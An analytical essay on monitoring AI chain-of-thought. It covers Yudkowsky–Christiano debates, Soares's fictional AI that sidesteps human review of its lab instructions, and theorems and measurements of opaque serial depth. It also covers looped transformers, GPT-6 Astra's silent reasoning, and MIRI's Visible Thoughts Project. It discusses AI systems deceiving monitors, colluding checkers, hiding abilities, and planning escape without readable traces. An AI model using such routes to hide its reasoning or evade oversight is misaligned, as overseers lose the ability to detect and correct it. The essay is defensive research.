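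The objection also applies much more strongly to some uses of visible thoughts than to others. Process supervision and imitation both require people to judge or demonstrate each step. A monitor looking for deception needs only some sign if the nurse intends to falsify the chart, not her reasons for thinking that a patient will get worse. The dispute is therefore over whether all of the system's useful judgements must pass through readable steps, which inspection doesn't require.

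In argument 33, Yudkowsky claims that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. If so, nobody could read those thoughts even with a perfect view of the network. He applied this to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, so the claim is partly about existing systems. He considered it very likely but gave little argument for it.

Christiano considers the matter very unclear. He suggests that even if language is a poor record of human thought, a system could learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, because it gets almost immediate feedback on each prediction. He also suggests that much of an AI's scientific knowledge might come from an explicit process of inquiry that people would recognize. He originally claimed that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of the world. After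 a reader questioned this, he agreed that it was wrong, though he still expected AI's contribution by then to be large.

This argument counts more against Hubinger's transparency tools than against the chain of thought, because a network with strange internal concepts can still write ordinary English. A reader could still be misled if an important concept has no English word, because the network may use it without writing it down or express it with a word that means something slightly different. How much this happens depends on how closely a network's concepts match human ones, which researchers can now partly study by looking inside networks.

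### Building on human thoughts

Yudkowsky's argument 32 is a separate objection to the hope that an AI might imitate human thoughts. He holds that words record only the surface of human thinking. The rest is never written down, so nobody can put it in a dataset or train an AI to copy it directly. He concludes that an AI trained only on words and other readable material would probably not become powerful. It might if it were clever enough to work out how the people who wrote the words think, but then some other intelligence inside it would be doing that work, and the AI would no longer be imitating human thought in any useful sense.

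Christiano thinks this is fairly plausible but not obvious. By 2022, progress in language models had moved him to roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI began to transform the world. He also points out that many methods lie between copying individual steps of reasoning and training only on results. Current reasoning models use one of these, learning first from human text and then from rewards for correct answers. Their success shows that human text can be a good starting point for a capable reasoner, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about systems trained entirely by imitation.

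The disagreement is over whether an AI can reconstruct the unwritten part of human thinking without becoming unlike a human thinker. Psychologists have relevant evidence on how much people can report about their own thinking. If the unwritten part is large, human thinking will be harder to imitate, but this has little effect on whether people can inspect an AI's reasoning, since an AI could think in a completely inhuman way and still write down a plan to deceive.

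Amplification tries to get around the limits of a single person's thoughts by combining many of them. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long challenge to this idea, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood Christiano's plan. He pictured a large tree of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole problem. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following rules for handling symbols.

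The challenge can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's good intentions can guide only what that person understands.
2. If the tree is solving a hard enough problem, nobody in it understands the solution.
3. So the good intentions of the people do not make the tree's output good.

This is a serious problem for visible thoughts because every message in such a tree is a sentence that somebody wrote and can read. If Yudkowsky is right, people could read every step and still be unable to follow the reasoning as a whole.

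As a test case, he imagined workers who each know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how the tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. The only way he could see was for the workers to carry out the instructions of a smarter program that they didn't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer. They wouldn't be able to tell whether the result was being used for good or ill.

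Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment results from specific kinds of optimization. The plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this harmful optimization, combine them into more capable systems without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful search without realizing it, in which case the plan fails. But he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time. He described the remaining disagreement as being about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and proposed testing it on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results.

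Premise 2 is therefore the disputed one, and no general argument is likely to settle it. Some hard problems, such as large engineering projects, clearly split into parts that people can understand. But engineers spend years learning their subject, and usually somebody knows how the parts fit together. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he had doubts about workers who start each day with no memory of the last.

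They also disagreed about how closely the AI has to imitate the people in the tree. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, which Yudkowsky considered the most interesting idea in the plan. But imitating someone exactly can take more ability than outperforming them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI that could imitate people exactly to be dangerous already, and a less exact imitation might do something those people never would. Language models have since become good at writing like people without becoming superintelligent, which weakens the first concern. The second remains, because a system with different aims may still produce writing that readers can't tell from a person's.

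Comparing the imitation with real people would be a slow way to find such a flaw, as Yudkowsky tried to show with some rough arithmetic. Suppose a dishonest predictor waits for a billion suitable places in a very large exchange of messages, and in each place gives a harmful message one chance in a million. About a thousand harmful messages would get through. In each of those places the predictor must give slightly less probability to what a real person would write. Each comparison with a real person therefore multiplies the odds that it is honest by 0.999999, so after n comparisons the odds have changed by this factor:

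(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

Getting evidence of 1,000 to 1 against the predictor takes about seven million comparisons. Each one requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 19,000 years of human thought.

Christiano guessed that a better mathematical method would need only a few comparisons for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about comparing many predictors, for other reasons, and he agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible. He put more hope in what he called informed oversight, in which a smarter system judges a weaker one with some insight into how the weaker one thinks. That insight could come, for example, from a second model that shares the weaker system's weights and produces explanations. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if somebody showed that either informed oversight or reliable worst-case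 behavior was impossible. So amplification, which takes its readable steps from people, also needs a way to read the AI's thinking.

### Systems smarter than their readers

A reader might see every thought and still not be able to judge it. Yudkowsky's argument 28 is that a system smarter than people in some field will consider options they would not, so people can't check all of its options or foresee all the consequences of the one it chooses. He adds that its outputs act through the real world, which people only partly understand. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design uses physical laws that nobody had discovered yet. By this reasoning, if people can fully understand a plan's effects in advance, the system that made it must be weaker than they are in that field.

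Christiano replies that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. For example, people who could never have designed an air conditioner can tell that it works by feeling the cold air. But this may not hold for checking for harm. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge, a user asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. She can easily run the program and see that it works, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Ordinary research is a poor guide to this second kind of checking, because laboratory equipment is rarely built to deceive its users.

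An AI that makes memory chips transmit a signal is a good case for visible thoughts. The finished program may look innocent, but someone had to work out the method, and if the AI did so in a long series of written steps, a monitor could find those steps without being able to detect the signal. Reading thoughts is less helpful when the harm is unintended, because the AI may not have foreseen it either. So argument 28 doesn't rule out reading for intentions, but it limits what people can conclude from a plan with no bad intention in it.

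Other AI systems could also help readers. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate with each other instead of with people, and a system checking another's plan might let a bad one through in return for a share of the benefits. Christiano answers that developers can use training to select for systems that raise convincing objections to each other's proposals, so they don't have to depend on the checker's goodwill. He thinks such bargains are unlikely to be important among early systems because those systems will be too messy to reason reliably about each other's code.

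Even an AI's intentions may be unreadable if it controls what it displays. According to argument 31, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is and whether it understands its situation. A chain of thought is a visible output, so it would be no more trustworthy than the AI's final answer.

The necessity argument is the best reply. A system can choose what to write only within the limits of what it can work out without writing, and a sophisticated deception may itself take a lot of reasoning. On hidden abilities, Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expects that before any system could develop advanced nanotechnology, one will have visibly done something slightly less impressive. He also thinks people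 can study deceptive behavior before it becomes dangerous. This work has already begun, and Korbak and colleagues report that when models have pretended to have desirable goals, their chain of thought has often reflected the pretense.

Those models could deceive but hadn't yet learned to hide it from a reader, whereas the argument is about systems that can do both. Its disputed premise is that a system capable of dangerous deception could plan it without leaving readable traces. That may be false for one generation of models and true for a later one, so a favorable test result applies only to the model tested.

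Both sides of that dispute assume there is a deceptive plan to find. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes deception that arises from thoughts that are each harmless and useful. Its example is a fictional AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. The AI's developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that it automatically drops any thought about evading human review, and even thoughts about the review itself.

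1. The AI notices that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people stop to review the instructions, but the AI can't think about that. From the pattern it infers a small chance that the laboratory will be out of action for 200 years.
2. It looks for the cause and finds that unusual instructions also produce delays, and that delays vary with the style of the questions people have asked it that day. Its next thoughts would be about the reviewers, so they stop.
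3. Another part of the AI notices that the reasoning has stalled. It applies a general technique that has worked before, which is to translate a problem into an abstract network of points and connections and then search for a solution.
4. The search finds one: wait for a particular weekday, and send about a dozen short requests before the long one.

The AI has now found a way around human review without any thought that its training recognized as deceptive. Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to fail in exactly this way, but he uses it to support a more general argument. If deceiving people would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem solver tends to discover useful facts. Training against deceptive thoughts blocks only the forms of thought that it covers. Developers can't also block general techniques, such as looking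 at a problem in a different way, without crippling the AI. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore tend to arrive at deception through thoughts that the training didn't cover.

Soares suggests two solutions. Developers could build an AI that would not advance its goals by deceiving anyone, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its techniques in this way, which he thinks would require understanding its mind much more deeply than most people expect.

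Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, commented on a draft that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internals faithfully, rather than simply penalize deception. He also wondered why the AI would turn to an abstract graph when a more mundane way around the obstacle should be easier to find. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalizing deception might be enough. He thought training an AI to report on itself would run into a similar problem, because the AI might understand its internals but not care about reporting them.

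One could also reply that an AI might come to value honesty as a goal in itself. It would then notice and avoid accidental deception with the same general techniques it uses to get experiments done. This is close to Soares's first solution, and he agrees that it would work, but nobody knows how to instill such a goal reliably. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI's honesty will extend to new situations as fast as its problem-solving ability does.

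The story also gives less reason for pessimism about inspecting thoughts than about training on them. In step 3, the abstract network contains points that represent particular people and numbers for how carefully each of them tends to check. A monitor that read the entire record and could interpret the points would have a good chance of detecting a plan to get past the reviewers. The detector in the story fails because it judges each thought separately and recognizes only familiar forms. Soares would probably not be very reassured by this, since he expects a real AI's thoughts to be much harder to read than those in his story.

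He also says that training young AI systems to avoid deception might seem easy, but that this early success would be little evidence that the method will keep working. This may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test. Christiano similarly complains that Yudkowsky's predictions tend to apply only at some later point and so leave no track record to assess. Good results from current models can't refute him or Yudkowsky, but neither has shown at what level of ability the problem would begin.

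### Whether partial visibility is enough

The case for relying on readable thoughts therefore doesn't have to cover superintelligence. It can be a case about a limited period, with three premises:

1. AI systems will be able to help substantially with safety research before they can reliably hide a dangerous plan from a monitor.
2. During this period, monitoring will catch enough misbehavior for developers to use the systems fairly safely.
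3. The research will produce better methods before monitoring stops working.

If all three hold, even incomplete and temporary visibility would be very valuable. Korbak and colleagues are more cautious and describe monitoring as an imperfect layer of protection to use alongside other methods. Such a layer doesn't have to be very accurate. When the model can easily try again, developers can tolerate many false alarms.

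Christiano supports the first premise. In 2022 he expected AI systems to become useful for suggesting ideas, finding problems in them and proposing changes well before they could double the pace of AI research, and to speed up alignment research greatly by the time they could. Developers now use language models heavily in AI research, though people disagree about how much this helps with the harder problems of alignment. Christiano also warned that help from AI systems doesn't make the alignment problem go away, since there is no guarantee that they will solve what people could not.

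Yudkowsky rejects the first premise. He argues that any system weak enough to be safe by default is too weak to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. He also doubts that detecting a problem helps much. If DeepMind found that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, DeepMind still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without such plans. A less careful company might then build a dangerous one two years later.

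He is right that a warning is not a solution, but it gives a developer the chance to go back to an earlier version of the model, study what went wrong and show the evidence to others. Christiano expects early systems to reduce the danger in several ways, including research and convincing demonstrations of risk, and he doesn't think any single act has to be decisive. The value of a warning then depends on how governments and competing companies respond, which has little to do with whether the thoughts are readable.

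A developer could most easily go wrong on the second premise. Korbak and colleagues caution that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful part internally. They expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become capable of more complex reasoning without text. A monitor could still raise few alarms as this happens, so developers would have to measure separately how much each new model can work out without writing it down.

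## Mathematical limits on reasoning without written steps

The argument that dangerous reasoning will show up in a chain of thought depends on the claim that a transformer must use the text to carry out a long enough series of dependent steps. Mathematicians have proved versions of this claim, under assumptions that matter in practice. This limit also depends on the network's design, which developers have begun to change.

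### Why one forward pass is limited

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below it. Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how much work a forward pass can do in sequence. A model with 100 layers does about 100 rounds of work before it writes a token, however hard the question is.

Attention, the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens, doesn't remove this limit. When the model processes a new token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for the earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 41 or above. A result from the top of the network gets back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it. The next forward pass adds another 100 rounds, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 dependent rounds, provided that the written tokens can carry whatever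 each pass needs from the one before. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits of information at most, while the network's internal state for that token is a list of thousands of numbers.

### A problem worked both ways

Five cards start in the order ABCDE, and the task is to find their order after a series of shuffles. Each shuffle is a five-digit code that gives the old position of each card in the new order. For example, 21345 swaps the first two cards, and 51234 moves the last card to the front. Mathematicians call this composing permutations.

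A model that can write simply records the order after each shuffle.

| Shuffle | Effect | Order the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 21345 | Swap the first two cards | BACDE |
| 51234 | Move the last card to the front | EBACD |
| 54321 | Reverse the order | DCABE |
| 13245 | Swap the second and third cards | DACBE |

Each line depends only on the previous line and one new shuffle, so a few layers can compute it easily. The same layers can handle a list of any length, because a longer list only adds more lines.

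A model that must answer immediately has to do all of this inside one forward pass. If it applies the shuffles one after another, it needs at least one round per shuffle and runs out of layers on a long list. It can use fewer rounds by combining neighboring shuffles. The first two are equivalent to the single shuffle 52134, and the last two to 53421. The model can work out both in the same round and combine them in the next, which again gives DACBE. Four shuffles take two rounds this way, and 1,000 shuffles take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but very slowly.

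### The theorems

Researchers state these limits in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows and a size that grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates.

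Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, considered transformers with a constant number of layers. Earlier work had established that if such a model stores its numbers with finite precision and writes nothing before its answer, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for models that use a constant number of bits for each number, and then showed what writing adds:

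- **No written steps:** problems the model can solve ⊆ AC⁰
- **T written steps:** problems the model can solve ⊇ problems that circuits of size T can solve

The second result requires the list of numbers that the model holds for each token to grow in proportion to log n. With enough written steps, a shallow transformer can evaluate a deep circuit one gate at a time.

Circuits in AC⁰ can't even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. The card problem includes this task as a special case, because if every shuffle either swaps the first two cards or does nothing, the final order shows whether the number of swaps was odd. So no transformer of this kind can solve the card problem for lists of every length without writing intermediate steps.

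In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how the number of written steps matters. They allowed each number about log n bits, which is more realistic for long inputs, and slightly generalized the way a transformer rescales its numbers between layers. A number of steps proportional to log n adds very little. A number proportional to n lets the model solve every problem that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can solve by reading its input once, and the card problem is one of these. With a polynomial number of steps, the result is an exact match:

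problems solvable with polynomially many written steps = P

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives the same summary of this last result. One direction is easy, since a computer can simulate each forward pass in polynomial time. The other direction requires the transformer to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the written tokens record the machine's state and tape contents. The transformer adds up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back for the last symbol written there and carries out the next step.

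The case against silent reasoning is partly conjecture, however. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although nearly all theorists believe it is. The claim that models with log n bits per number can't solve the card problem in one pass rests on a similar unproved belief. Experiments agree with the theory. Li and colleagues found that written steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and working out a circuit's output, especially in models with few layers.

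### What the theorems leave open

These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the network stays the same, and they concern the hardest inputs of each length. Neither condition holds for a particular model given a particular task. In principle, a network with 100 layers has more than enough depth to work through a list of 1,000 shuffles by combining them in pairs, though training might never find that method. A model may also recognize a familiar kind of question and answer correctly without working through it. The limit is more likely to matter for problems with no known shortcut, such as repeated squaring. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that shallow circuits also cannot do one form of planning under uncertainty, if widely believed conjectures are true. That is encouraging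 for anyone hoping to catch an AI making plans, but it too describes worst cases, and many harmful plans are simple.

The theorems don't require the written tokens to be readable either. The proofs use tokens to represent the states of a machine, and any distinct symbols would work. A model that replaced each word in its chain of thought with its own arbitrary code word could in theory compute the same things, so readability has to come from the natural language prior.

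Even tokens with no content can help a transformer solve a problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to solve two artificial problems with a row of dots in place of reasoning. The models couldn't solve them when they answered immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training. The dots help because the network runs its layers at every position, so extra positions let it do more computation in parallel. They don't allow a longer series of steps, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

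Recent models can benefit from filler without special training, and a monitor that read the filler would learn nothing about the extra computation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra had to answer immediately, with a string of counting numbers added to the end of the question. With 500 of these numbers, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and several other tests showed no clear change.

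### Measuring opaque serial depth

Since the theorems don't give a limit for any particular model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a number that developers could calculate, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation that a system can do without passing through something people can read. Counting layers would give a rough measure, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues translate the network into a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

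For the Google Gemma 3 models examined, the calculated circuit depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. These are upper bounds because somebody might find a shallower circuit that does the same thing. They also describe what the architecture allows and don't measure how much silent reasoning the models do.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for this. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In their version, a written token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if developers have not added new kinds of output beyond that material, and if they have not trained the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of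 data. For a standard transformer with L layers, an internal state of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they estimate:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean "round up". A model with 100 layers, a state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only 100 and doubling the size of the state adds 400. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model that reasons in ordinary text and has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown only slowly in recent years, and developers have mostly given models more steps by letting them write more.

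An important limitation of this measure is that the calculated depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training starts. A low depth is therefore a reason to think that long reasoning must appear in the tokens, but not that anyone will understand them.

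### Designs that loosen the limit

Some designs let a model continue reasoning without turning its results into words, which researchers call latent reasoning. An early example is COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues at Meta described in 2024. An ordinary model uses its final internal state to choose a token, and only the token goes back to the first layer. COCONUT skips the choice and feeds the whole state back as the next input. The model can therefore pass on more than the 17 bits a token holds, and developers can train it by adjusting these states directly, which they can't do with a discrete choice of word.

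The drawback is that opaque depth now grows with the number of thoughts. If the model in the example above took 1,000 such steps before answering, its opaque depth would be 1,000 × 8,600, or 8.6 million, compared with 8,600 if it had written 1,000 words. The mathematical reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text would no longer hold.

Recurrent depth is a milder change, at least in its basic form. Geiping and colleagues described such a design in 2025, and people also call it a looped transformer. It works as follows for each token:

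1. The first layers turn the text so far into an internal state.
2. That state passes through a block of middle layers.
3. The output of the block goes back to the start of the same block, which processes it again with the same weights. This happens a set number of times, or a number that varies with the task, and the model writes nothing in between.
4. The last layers turn the final state into a token. The model writes it, and the process starts again for the next token.

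*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The state goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model's opaque depth is about the same as that of an ordinary transformer with eight layers. The danger therefore depends on how many times the model loops, rather than on looping itself. If the number of loops is constant, the depth is too, and limits of the kind Li and colleagues proved still apply. Those limits no longer hold if the number of loops can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

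Developers have good reasons to want looped transformers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which they matched standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. But repeating a layer helps a model less than adding a new one, because a new layer can store additional knowledge. Each loop also takes computing power that the model could use to write more tokens. As long as these limits hold, developers have some incentive to keep the number of loops small.

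Geiping and colleagues also proposed a feature that can undo this reassurance. A transformer stores what each layer computed for earlier tokens, and they suggested letting different rounds of the loop share one store. The first round for a new token could then read the results of the last round for the previous token. Information would go from the end of the computation back to the beginning without passing through a word, and Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the opaque depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

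### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to Kahn, the method applies to only part of the architecture, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and the looping happens between its tokens. Kahn's description of the final answer as the only natural language that a looped model produces is therefore not true of every such model.

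Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is very different from a model that takes a thousand silent steps. Outsiders can't check the claim because they don't know the depth of either model, but Pachocki has promised more details. The comparison with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may also understate how much depth has increased recently. Sheffield and colleagues think the models OpenAI released just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

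Some critics object to the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A small number of loops in Astra doesn't answer this objection, and developers could easily raise the number once they have the machinery in place.

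OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but whether looping helps explain this is disputed. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the position paper on monitoring, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the change to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, addressed the question in an article a few days after the release. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), which published the article in Chinese, he concluded that looping is not the cause. His explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so it needs less text. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

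Raschka's explanation fits the shorter chains of thought quite well, but it accounts less fully for Astra's results without written steps, where the model solves much harder problems than earlier models did. General ability might explain those results too, since a better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers. A fair test would compare models with the same training but different numbers of loops, and nobody has published one for Astra.

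### How much models can do without writing

A direct way to study silent reasoning is to make a model answer immediately and see how hard the questions can get. Researchers often report the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra this way on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, since the model could recall answers without working them out if its training data included the test problems or very similar ones. The institute also had limited time for testing and did not test whether Astra could use this ability to evade a monitor.

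The post that tested filler gives an independent estimate, based on a wider range of tasks from Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*. Astra produced no reasoning tokens in these tests. Its scores were much higher than those of GPT-5.5 on many of the tasks:

| Task, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
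| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

These scores are hard to turn into a single horizon, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks and the collection has too few long tasks. A straightforward calculation on the tasks with short answers gave 2.5 hours, with enormous uncertainty. When the testers added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets with almost no variation in Astra's performance gave 9 minutes instead. The testers think the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

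One reader questioned the imaginary tasks, which is reasonable because they account for most of the difference between 2.5 hours and 19 minutes. The testers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long ones. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate's agreement with the institute's figure weaker support than it looks. The increase since GPT-5.5, whose horizon was about 3 minutes, is better supported because it also appears in the raw scores. *Think Fast* had forecast a later increase, to a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

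A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that Astra does half an hour of human thinking in one pass. A person may spend that time recalling facts, trying methods that don't work or checking arithmetic, and a network can avoid much of this by recognizing the type of problem. Among the sets of tasks that gave usable estimates, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to more than two hours on spotting sabotage in records of another AI's actions. The most relevant horizon for safety would be the one for planning to deceive. The wider range of tasks includes two tests of strategic scheming, but neither gave a usable horizon, because Astra's results varied too little on one and the estimate for the other was too uncertain.

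In a standard transformer, short stretches of silent planning don't add up to a long one. Sheffield and colleagues note that if a model reasons in ordinary text, the opaque depth of an entire run is no greater than that of a single forward pass. Another reader worried that even four minutes of silent planning is enough to consider escaping and to think of harmless-looking ways to start, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. A model can reach the same short plan at every token, but to build on it for long it has to write something or act, and either leaves a record that a monitor can examine. This protection would disappear if developers gave the model a memory made of internal states or let it pass those states from one token to the next.

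## Collecting human thoughts as data: the Visible Thoughts Project

A developer who wants an AI to imitate human thoughts needs a large written record of them. Very little exists, because people publish their stories and decisions but rarely the thinking that led to them. In the Visible Thoughts Project, which Soares announced in November 2021, MIRI tried to create such a record by paying authors to write it. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make it easier to understand. MIRI thought this might also make the model more capable, though that was not the goal.

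MIRI chose text adventures, games in which a dungeon master describes a scene, a player types what her character does, and the dungeon master describes the result. In AI Dungeon, a well-known game at the time, a language model played the dungeon master. One reason for the choice was that paragraphs of English were among the things AI systems then produced best. The other was that an unusually introspective author could plausibly write down how she decides what should happen next, while it would be much harder to explain a skill such as recognizing a face.

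### What the authors wrote

MIRI's guide for authors calls each story a run and divides it into steps. Each step is one complete exchange between the dungeon master and the player, and has six parts. The table paraphrases an early step from MIRI's example. The main character, whom authors always call Prota in the thoughts, is a new student at a school of magic. He is on his way to breakfast with his roommate, Lior, and has just heard a shout.

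| Part of the step | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Thoughts before the prompt | Morven, an aggressive first-year student and Fire mage, is shouting because there is a zombie. Lior recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. |
| Prompt, which the player reads | Lior thinks the shout came from Morven and hopes the school won't burn down. |
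| Thoughts after the prompt | None |
| Action, which the player types | She asks whether they should go and look, or whether that would be too dangerous. |
| Thoughts after the action | Prota is talking to Lior. |
| Outcome | The dungeon master repeats the question as something the character says to Lior. |

The player doesn't see the thoughts, so she learns only that Lior is nervous about fire. Someone who reads the thoughts also knows about the zombie, and can guess what the characters will find if they go to look.

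MIRI asked authors to mark each thought according to its kind:

- Plain text for reasoning inside the fictional world, such as that Lior must have met the other students already.
- Parentheses for reasoning about the story as a story, such as that the shout serves to introduce the zombies.
- Square brackets for facts to remember later, such as that Morven is a Fire mage.
- Braces, which were optional, for thoughts about the author's own thinking, such as that she has run out of ideas and needs to take the plot in a new direction.

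MIRI calls reasoning inside the world Watsonian and reasoning about the story Doylist, after Sherlock Holmes's companion, Watson, and their author, Conan Doyle. Asked why Holmes ran into a thief in an alley, Watson would say the thief was walking back from the pub, while Conan Doyle would say the characters were stuck and he had to get them a clue. Doylist thoughts also include anything the dungeon master thinks about the real player. A reader worried about deception would care most about Doylist thoughts, since an AI trying to manipulate its user would have to think about the user.

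The square brackets address the short input length of the models of the time. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about five steps, so Morven's name would soon drop out of its input. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could learn from the authors to write itself notes that would keep a long story consistent.

### The planned training and its two tests

MIRI planned to retrain a large existing model, such as GPT-3, in two modes. One mode would read the history of the run, or as much of the recent part as would fit, and predict the next thought. The other would read the same history plus that thought and write the next prompt. With h for the history, t for the thought and y for the prompt, training would make these two quantities as small as possible:

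thought mode: −log p(t | h)

story mode: −log p(y | h, t)

Both losses are small when the model gives a high probability to what the human author wrote. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives her words a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gives them one in a hundred. After training, the model would write a thought, use it to write a prompt, wait for the player, and repeat.

Soares described two signs of success. An observer with no special training should be able to read the thoughts and accurately predict what happens next in the story. And a person who dislikes how the story is going should be able to edit a thought and change the story in a controllable way. For example, if an experimenter edits a thought so that the zombie is a student in a costume, but the characters go to look and meet a real zombie anyway, the model has failed.

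The editing test is more informative than the prediction test, because an observer could predict the story well even if the thoughts and the story each followed separately from the history, as the working and the answer did in GPT-3.5's additions. The prediction test is still needed to check that people can follow the thoughts.

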